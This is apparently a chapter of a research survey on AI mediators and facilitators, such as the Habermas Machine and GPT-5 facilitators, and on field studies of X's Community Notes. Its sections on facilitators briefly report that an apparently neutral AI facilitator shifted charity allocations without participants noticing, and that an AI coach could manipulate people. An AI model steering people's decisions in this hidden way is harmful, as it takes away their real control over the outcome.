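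1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
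6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule compares statements two at a time. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two do not. Statement A takes the majority's side, C takes the minority's, and B is a compromise. Two majority members rank them A, B, C, the third ranks them B, A, C, and the minority rank them C, B, A. B then beats both A and C by three votes to two, although only one person put it first. But if the third member also ranked A first, A would win. Unlike Community Notes, this rule does not require support from both sides, so a united majority can choose its own statement.

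To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but not significantly different from the human ones in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

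The machine's lead over amateur mediators is modest. The human mediators had no critique round and wrote shorter statements, although the machine's statements still received more endorsements after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's speed may matter more than this lead to the case for cooperative AI, because it took seconds to write what took a person several minutes.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group that agreed with a position minus the share that disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. In the first of three cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

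This suggests that the group statement brought people together, and that seeing other people's views was not enough. AI may not be essential, though. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won. The experiment is therefore better evidence for this kind of mediation, in which people deal privately with a go-between, than for any ability unique to AI. AI does, however, make such mediation cheap enough to use often.

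A mediator could also produce agreement by favoring the majority. To check for this, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a matching weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But people's own positions tended to move somewhat toward the majority, which gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority gained members in 20 to 26 percent.

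The results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the UK population. They met for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts. The machine also does not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have agreed on a statement repeating it.

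These tools may not improve automatically with each new AI model. The machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a fairly small model that DeepMind had trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. When the researchers tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given only written instructions for the task, it seemed to do worse. Today's models are much stronger than either and might not need the extra training. In 2024, however, data on what people had endorsed helped more than a more capable model did, and collecting such data takes many people's time.

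*AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) suggests that participants may have trusted the AI mediator because it seemed objective, without understanding how its designers had chosen to rank statements and tune the models. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that a person had written the mediator's statements.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

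Later experiments have put AI into live text conversations, usually among three strangers. The results are mixed, partly because the tasks differ.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues asked 138 groups to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw four facts about each candidate that the whole group saw, and two that nobody else did. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but the group could find this out only by pooling what its members knew. People tend to do this badly because they keep discussing what everyone already knows. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without access to the ratings or the answer. When it judged that it could help, it summarized the discussion, encouraged a quiet member or argued for another candidate.

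The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate was 32.6 percent without AI and 56.5 percent with it, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the six private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7.

Part of this gain may come from easier agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high with AI. When two members were right, a facilitator would raise the score just by persuading the third to join them.

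Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found no such gain on a question without a right answer. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide a real budget of $7,200 among charities after five-minute chats. In the main comparison, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI, one with a facilitator that summarized, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it noticed problems such as hasty agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, though most groups agreed closely anyway, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation in the transcripts was no more equal than without one.

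The facilitators also changed where the money went. Allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the more active facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarized. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made them seem more reasonable. The analysis was exploratory, and researchers should check the size of the effect in another experiment. But if an apparently neutral facilitator can shift decisions by accident, its owner could probably use it to shift them deliberately, and users who were satisfied with it would have little reason to complain.

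The two experiments fit the distinction between conflicts that come from missing information and conflicts over values. The hiring groups had useful facts they had failed to share, and a facilitator could help them share those facts. The charity groups mostly had to weigh one good cause against another. The hiring task was much easier than diplomacy, though, because all three members earned the same bonus for the right answer and none had a reason to hide anything.

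AI can also prepare people for group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in 391 groups to spend seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes.

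Discussions scored higher after people used the chatbot, on a standard index of quality that measures whether people give reasons and respect counterarguments. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone did not significantly improve the discussions and left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

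The language model that scored the discussions, Gemma 4, had also acted as the chatbot, so its scores might be biased toward a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a second Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found them reliable. This reduces the concern about bias but does not remove it.

Other studies suggest that simpler or quieter moderation may be enough. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform that needs none. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator that had learned when to speak intervened about a quarter less often than an "expert" facilitator designed for the task, and participants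 found their groups about equally productive.

### Merged notes, and people who stay away

A mediator can also work for people who never meet. *Supernotes* (2024), which Jay Baxter of Community Notes co-wrote, tested an AI system that merges volunteers' proposed notes on a post into one new note. Participants rated the merged notes more helpful than the best existing notes, and better on sources, clarity and neutral language. The merged notes also scored higher when the researchers ran the ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, so the improvement was not limited to one political side.

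This supports the idea that better wording can get notes shown that would otherwise stay hidden. But the experiment took place outside X, and the researchers asked participants to read and rate the notes. On X, a merged note would still have to get ratings from enough volunteers while people were reading the post.

All these experiments study people who agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found what it calls an AI penalty: people were less willing to take part in a deliberation that used AI than in one run by humans, and they expected the one that used AI to be of lower quality. The survey had 1,850 respondents in Germany, according to Sharoff (2026) in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*.

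Most respondents had probably never tried AI-run deliberation. Trying it may change their minds, since most of Parisi and colleagues' participants preferred it after trying both. But those participants had signed up for paid online studies and may have been unusually comfortable with technology. If skeptics stay away from a real consultation, the results can misrepresent the public even if the mediator represents every participant perfectly.

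### From five people to a thousand

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider whether the Habermas Machine could work for much larger groups. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that it is hard for one process to include many people, treat them equally and have them think carefully. A referendum includes many people and treats them equally, but involves little deliberation. A citizens' assembly gives a few hundred people time to think and leaves everyone else out.

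For participation, they propose mediation in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

Merging in layers can also distort the result. If 1,000 people were split into ten clusters of ten tables, with ten people at each table, and six out of ten were enough to decide the outcome at each level, then 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people in the right places could outweigh the other 784. The Habermas Machine would reduce this effect as long as its statements kept including minority views, but nobody has tested whether those views would remain after three rounds of merging.

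Equal influence depends on how accurately the model predicts each person's rankings. If its predictions are less accurate for some people, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, those people will have less influence on which statements the group sees. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. To improve the quality of discussion, they suggest AI that supplies reliable information or helps people express their views, but warn that an AI acting as a personal coach could also manipulate people.

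People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator works, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This is one reason some developers want AI delegates to take part on people's behalf.

### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

Some critics think the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with a machine that generates consensus, including the kind of agreement it produces. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Habermas never proposed organizing deliberation around consensus, and a system that optimizes for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to work out their own positions by talking to each other.

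In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes the related criticism that participants write and vote alone, while the machine relates their views to each other. A language model also drafted the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. That was a reasonable precaution in an experiment, but it means the results may not apply to the disputes that most need a mediator.

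Suppose residents disagree about whether to close a polluting factory. A statement that everyone wants both clean air and jobs might win almost unanimous approval but not help the council decide. If Volpe's objection is right, the residents might have learned more from arguing without reaching agreement.

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, had partly anticipated this in 2024, when they wrote that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, not because they share a single view. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. The residents' statement could say that they agree on stricter monitoring and disagree on closure, which would narrow the question left for the council or a vote to settle. The machine's statements are proposals that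 people can reject.

This is a good account of what an AI mediator could do, but the machine's training rewards approval and has no separate reward for identifying disagreements. If people prefer a comfortable statement to an honest list of their differences, the machine will learn to write the comfortable one. Zaghouani proposes that every draft should list the remaining conflicts and link each clause to the contributions behind it, and that people should be able to challenge how it represents them. Another option is to give decision-makers several statements, as generative social choice does. Either approach would make the result less tidy but probably more useful.

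### Whether people still add accuracy

These trials mostly compare groups that have AI with groups that do not. But whether competition will push people out of decisions depends on how well people working with AI perform compared with AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence, though now mainly of historical interest. It analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to lose accuracy when people made decisions and to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image.

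Results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together only 69 percent. People who were good at the task seemed to know when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at it often overruled the AI when it was right.

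Some simple mathematics shows why a weaker partner can make the result worse. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a number, and neither is consistently too high or too low. The person's typical error is *h*, the AI's is *a*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If they take a plain average, then:

mean squared error of the average = (*a*² + *h*² + 2*rah*) ÷ 4

If the person and the AI each have a typical error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for either alone. If the person's typical error is 2, the average's mean squared error rises to 1.75, and the AI would do better alone. Giving the AI more weight helps, but even with the best possible weights, a less accurate person improves the estimate only if the correlation *r* is less than *a* ÷ *h*, the AI's typical error divided by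 the person's. The correlation must therefore be below 0.5 if the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, and below 0.1 if they are ten times as large.

In forecasting, AI has quickly narrowed the gap with people. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. AFP (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

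A tie is promising for cooperation because, when *a* and *h* are equal, the best combination beats either partner unless their errors are perfectly correlated. The Metaculus comparison did not test a combined team, so it cannot show how large the gain would be. If the bots keep improving faster than the professionals, people's errors will have to be less and less correlated with the bots' errors for people to add anything.

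In some work, AI may replace a colleague instead of improving the team. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals at one company developed product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as a team, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

In the hiring task, the group was useful because each member knew something the others did not. An AI with all three information sheets could simply have counted the "exceptional" ratings, without any discussion. In politics, too, people often have information that others lack, because they know how a policy affects them and what they would give up to change it. An AI needs to get that information from them, however well it reasons.

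### Accuracy and the right to decide

Even if people add nothing to accuracy, that alone doesn't justify letting AI decide. A doctor may know much better than a patient which treatment is most likely to work. That is a reason for the patient to listen to the doctor's advice, but the patient can still refuse the treatment. The patient has to live with the result, and may care more about spending the next month at home than about a slightly better chance of recovery.

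The same is true of many public decisions. The researchers built a right answer into the hiring task, but no researcher could do that for the question of whether 16-year-olds should vote. An AI might accurately predict the consequences of lowering the voting age, but people would still disagree about how much each consequence mattered. Those who have to obey the law also have a claim to take part in making it.

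The Habermas Machine preserves this distinction. It uses predicted rankings to select which statements people see, and then people vote. If the predictions became nearly perfect, an organizer might want to skip the vote to save time. The outcome would usually be the same, but nobody would have agreed to it. And without real votes for comparison, nobody would notice if the predictions became less accurate.

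Keeping the final decision with people leads to more errors when they are less accurate than the AI. In the hotel review experiment, involving people meant four fewer correct answers in every hundred. A society might gladly accept that loss for prison sentences but not for spam filters. An army or a company in a close contest may feel that it cannot accept any loss of accuracy unless its rivals have to accept one too.

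A formal right to decide also does not guarantee real control. The charity groups in Parisi and colleagues' experiment made every allocation themselves, but the facilitators still influenced where the money went. To keep control, people would need a way to detect that influence, such as regularly running the same discussion with a different facilitator or with none.

### Real stakes, strategy and time

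Most participants in these experiments earned a fixed payment, and the Habermas Machine's statements were not binding. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real. A landlord who might lose money under a new housing rule has more reason to mislead a mediator than a study participant who won't be affected by the outcome.

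The Habermas Machine may reward this behavior. Its revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, probably because those minorities had objected to the first draft. Someone who took part often might notice this and start objecting to drafts they found acceptable. Others would then have to exaggerate too, and the critiques would become a less and less accurate guide to what people wanted. People who use the system for only one to three hours in an experiment have little chance to learn such tactics.

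Short experiments also cannot show whether the benefits last. In Li and colleagues' study, sessions took about half an hour. People who had talked to the chatbot understood their opponents' reasons better than those who had watched the video, but the difference was no longer significant after the group discussion. Parisi and colleagues suspect that some of the enthusiasm for AI facilitators is due to novelty. People might tire of a facilitator that interrupts every weekly meeting, or rely on it so much that they can no longer run a meeting without it.

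Strangers who meet once also have no history together. In a real organization, a member may be quiet because the last person who disagreed with the manager lost a promotion, and a friendly message from an AI facilitator will not change that. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends starting with low-stakes uses and moving to more important ones as the tools are shown to work. This is sensible, but success in a neighborhood association would be weak evidence of how a mediator would handle a well-funded lobby's attempts to manipulate it.

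## Field data on Community Notes: accuracy, reach, gaps and manipulation

X began showing Community Notes to all its users in the United States in October 2022, and the system has since operated among real partisans and during real elections. Because X publishes the notes and the ratings, outsiders can measure how well the system performs. Most of the research covers the years before X admitted AI note writers, so it shows what volunteers achieved on their own.

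### The accuracy of displayed notes

The notes that reach the public seem to be mostly accurate. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of research and reports substantial agreement between the volunteers and professional fact-checkers. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, cites a study that found 97 percent of notes on vaccine misinformation accurate. The three researchers also checked 50 highly rated notes against X's own standards. Most used neutral language, and 64 percent cited a broad range of reliable sources. In the wider data, however, the researchers found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes with helpful status.

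The volunteers depend on professional reporting for much of this accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to established news outlets in at least 25.9 percent of notes and to fact-checking organizations in 3.5 percent. In the United States, 21.3 percent of the notes that cited fact-checkers reached helpful status, well above the average. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers, as Meta has in the United States, may therefore weaken the notes meant to replace them.

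### What happens to a post after a note appears

In an early test by X, users who could see notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely than a control group to like or repost misleading posts. A test like this cannot measure how much notes reduce a post's spread, because someone who sees a note and decides not to repost also keeps the post from followers in the control group. Researchers therefore compare posts instead of users, but X does not choose at random which posts get a note, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without one.

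Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 that had proposed notes. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never gained helpful status. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts in the hours before the note appeared, which made the note the likely cause of any later divergence. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

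After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts than their synthetic controls, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views. Over a post's whole life the reductions were much smaller, at 11.6 percent for reposts and 5.5 percent for views. The average noted post ended with 1,975 reposts, and Slaughter and colleagues estimate that it would have had 2,234 without the note. About three-quarters of those 2,234 came before the note appeared, and the note prevented 259, or 46.1 percent, of the roughly 560 that would otherwise have followed.

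Speed makes a great difference:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts in the group with the slowest notes gained 13.6 percent more views after the note than their controls, so very late notes may draw attention to old posts. These differences are only correlations, because posts that get quick notes may differ from the others in many ways.

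*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that displaying a note reduced the rate of reposting by 62.0 percent. The study applied another method, difference-in-differences, to posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It paired each noted post with a similar post that had no displayed note, and compared how the rate of reposting changed in each. For example, if reposts of the noted posts fell to 32 percent of their earlier rate, while reposts of their pairs fell to 80 percent as people lost interest, the estimated reduction would be 1 − 32 ÷ 80, or 60 percent. A displayed note also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

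The gap between 62.0 and 46.1 percent seems to come mostly from the different periods studied. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, the other team's estimates range from 45.6 to 55.2 percent, so two methods with different assumptions agree fairly well. Both methods are weakened by comparing noted posts with posts whose notes did not win approval, since some of those posts may have been accurate, or popular with loyal partisans who kept reposting them. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored high, and reached substantially the same conclusions.

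### Why the effect across the platform is smaller

Even if notes have a large effect on the posts that get them, their effect on misinformation as a whole can be small, depending on what share of misleading posts get a note. Slaughter and colleagues could not estimate that share because that would have required access to every post on X and a reliable way to identify the misleading ones. If 10 percent of misleading posts got notes, and all misleading posts were equally popular, an 11.6 percent reduction in reposts of each noted post would cut total reposts of misleading posts by about 1.2 percent. The true figure could be higher, because notes tend to appear on popular posts and may discourage people from posting falsehoods. It could be lower if readers take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true.

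Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, looked for an effect at this level in posts from July 2021 to April 2023. During that period, X extended notes first to all its US users and then to the rest of the world. The study found no evidence that either step reduced likes or reposts of misleading posts. The programme was still new, and the study could have missed a small effect, which is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

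Coverage can be poor when people most need quick corrections. de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts, with over 111 million views in total, that made false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. X displayed notes on only 10 percent of them, after a median of 46 hours. In a similar sample after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July, just over 20 percent of posts had a note displayed. Both samples are small. By Slaughter and colleagues' estimates, a note that appears after 46 hours prevents only a few percent of a post's reposts.

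### Slow notes, and notes without a verdict

The median time between a post's publication and the display of a note on it was 18.1 hours in the 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues, and 15.3 hours in early 2025 according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Of the reposts a noted post receives in its first 36 hours, half come within about six hours. In early 2025, half of the displayed notes gained helpful status within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, which suggests that most of the delay came before anyone wrote the note.

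Most notes never get a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.0 percent of notes calling a post misleading were rated "Helpful", 2.8 percent were rated "Not Helpful" and 85.2 percent stayed undecided. The helpful share is lower in some other counts, partly because they include notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X never displays.

The share of notes that succeed has also fallen, from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025, according to research cited by Truong and colleagues. In early 2023, 63 percent of new authors were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44 percent in late 2024. The two trends may be connected, because people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. About 1.3 million people had signed up as contributors by November 2025, but de la Fuente and colleagues report that activity had been fairly flat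 for two years. One percent of the people entitled to write notes have written 31.2 percent of them. A cooperative system needs enough human judgment to keep up with demand, and X does not seem to have it.

### Notes that disappear

A verdict can also change after X displays a note, because people continue to rate it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes, or 30.2 percent, later lost helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified users and people with many followers.

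To find out why, the researchers compared the ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39.3 percent on average, and by 89.5 percent for notes that later disappeared. The researchers then used past ratings to identify people who usually agreed or disagreed with the note's author. Once the note was public, the first group became more favorable to it and the second less favorable. The opponents supplied only 7.9 percent of the ratings in these hours, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without them, scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed.

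Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarized or strategic rating, not because they are bad. The rerun does not quite establish this, because removing mostly negative ratings will raise the score of almost any note. A rule that requires agreement between opposing groups is also supposed to withdraw a note if one group turns out to reject it, and some of the original verdicts were probably premature. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data.

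### Elections and other polarizing subjects

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 2026 study in *Science Advances* gives the fullest account of which notes fail to appear. It covers all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025.

Their finding that the model's single line matches the main political divide rests on a separate measure of X users' politics. This measure uses the members of parliament each user followed instead of ratings, since people tend to follow politicians they agree with. They could compare the two measures in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland. Given one post with notes on the positive side of the model's line and another with notes on the negative side, they could tell which was which from the two posters' politics about 81 percent of the time on average, from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland. Guessing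 would be right half the time.

The formula thus works as its designers intended in very different countries, but at a cost to notes on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that gained helpful status | All notes that did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
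| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The last column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes was wider than these numbers show. Thirty-nine percent of the notes about scams, fraud and impersonation gained helpful status.

The researchers picked out the election notes by keyword and did not check their accuracy. If partisans write worse notes during elections, raters may have been right to reject many of them, but other evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 notes about the 2024 US elections with the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

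*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a dispute in which the facts were unusually clear. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. Even the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 of the posts, which together had about 25 million views, and 51 of the notes corrected the claim. X displayed none of them, although nearly all had plenty of ratings.

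One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a serious failure for the cooperative-AI thesis, which depends on tools that help opposed groups settle important disputes. A dispute over a vote count with a public record should be among the easier ones to settle.

### Whether trust is worth the gaps

Defenders of the rule usually argue that people trust the notes because opposing groups have approved them. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 paper cites surveys in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all US adults said fact-checkers were biased. Someone who distrusts the source of a correction may ignore it, even if it is accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum seemed to trust Community Notes, including some whose own posts had received them. They suggest this trust could decline if notes appeared more often on controversial posts.

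Slaughter and colleagues' results are consistent with this defense. Notes reduced later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1 percent and of left-leaning posts by 41.8 percent, even though Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful.

People may trust Community Notes for their explanations rather than for their cross-group approval. According to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, people prefer notes to simple warning labels because notes explain what is wrong with a post, which professional fact-checkers can also do. To measure what cross-group approval adds, researchers could show people the same note and vary only what they say about who approved it.

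DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking. A platform using both could display a note when opposing groups agree on one, and a clearly labeled professional correction when raters deadlock over a matter of public record, such as a vote count. Many partisans would dismiss the correction, but other readers would see it, and notes would still require agreement between opposing groups.

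### Biased and coordinated raters

If ordinary partisans can keep a note hidden without planning to, an organized group can do it deliberately. Truong and colleagues tested this by adding saboteurs to their simulated raters. The saboteurs rated most notes honestly but marked down any good enough to display.

When the saboteurs attacked all good notes and made up about 12 percent of the raters, only bad notes appeared. In other simulations, the saboteurs attacked only good notes that leaned one way. Once they were about 20 percent of the raters, they suppressed all of those notes, while notes that leaned the other way appeared as usual. When the honest raters were polarized or selective about which notes they rated, saboteurs who made up as little as 5 percent of the raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

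X's filter for unreliable raters works as long as saboteurs are rare. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings match the consensus, so the filter no longer removes them.

Twenty percent of all raters on X would be about 230,000 people, but an attacker who targets only a few notes needs influence only among the people who rate those notes. The median note has 26 ratings, so a handful of accounts could matter, particularly if they rated honestly the rest of the time to get past the filter. The simulations did not include such a narrow attack.

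Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has reported what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others in the Conservative Party. They voted down 97 percent of the corrective notes and wrote their own notes, some with identical text, arguing that no correction was needed. An unusually large share of the corrective notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and it acknowledges that some of their arguments were correct.

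It is hard to tell how much difference the five accounts made. Displayed notes in the 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues had an average of 183 ratings, so five people would usually account for less than 3 percent of a note's ratings. That could be enough to hide a note that was barely above the threshold. But notes on prominent politicians' posts are more likely to disappear anyway, so other raters may have been mostly responsible.

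Influencers can bring in many more raters by asking their followers. De la Fuente and colleagues describe one who asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured" weather event. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made similar appeals 24 times in 2024, and 12 of those posts no longer have a visible note. About 30 percent of displayed notes disappear anyway, so about 7 of the 24 posts would be expected to lose theirs without an appeal. The difference suggests the appeals may have had an effect, but the numbers are small. The same researchers looked for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence of an effective one.

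Targeted sabotage leaves a pattern that outsiders can look for. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent, while other notes were hardly affected. To detect it, investigators need the ratings and a reliable way to tell which side each note favors, but the algorithm's own estimates of this become less accurate during an attack.

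### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

Meta is considering whether to extend its version of Community Notes beyond the United States. It asked the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its decisions about content, how to choose countries to leave out. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends that Meta should:

- omit countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it can show that it protects contributors' identities;
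- omit countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work;
- stay out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict;
- omit countries where people face persistent obstacles to internet access;
- avoid a launch before or during a major election if political institutions are at serious risk and its safeguards are inadequate;
- wait where it cannot yet handle a country's languages;
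- take extreme care where a single line cannot represent the divisions that drive political violence.

The board is more concerned that notes will cause harm than that they will be inadequate. For example, a government might identify a volunteer who corrected an official, or an ethnic majority might approve a false note about a minority. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results do not rule out the second harm, because all 13 countries they studied hold competitive elections, and a model that finds the main divide can still miss a minority that both sides dislike.

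The advice is precautionary. Meta gave the board only confidential summary figures, and the board did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States. The board's conditions would still exclude many of the places where false rumors do the most damage. Volunteers can correct each other well when they have independent media to cite and can take part safely. In a country that lacks these, the system has little basis for working well, even with better software.

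### What the platforms disclose, and what an owner can change

The three largest systems of this kind differ greatly in what they let outsiders see:

| | X | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating algorithm | Public code | Based on X's code, but Meta's own version is not public | Same core algorithm as X, but TikTok's own version is not public |
| Notes and individual ratings | Public | Not public in late 2025; Meta says it plans to match X | Not public in late 2025 |
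| Figures for 2025 | Outsiders can calculate their own | About 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, with about 6 percent published | More than 80,000 contributors |
| Professional fact-checking | Not part of the system | Ended in the United States, continues elsewhere with less funding | Continues alongside the notes |

X's disclosure has gaps too. Its files identify posts only by number, so researchers have to collect the text themselves, and by then many of the posts have been deleted (33.4 percent of those with displayed notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data). Contributors use pseudonyms, and the public knows little about who they are. Indicator found that the most active one was tied to a cybersecurity start-up that automatically posts notes about cryptocurrency scams. Indicator has also reported that X's data releases sometimes pause without explanation.

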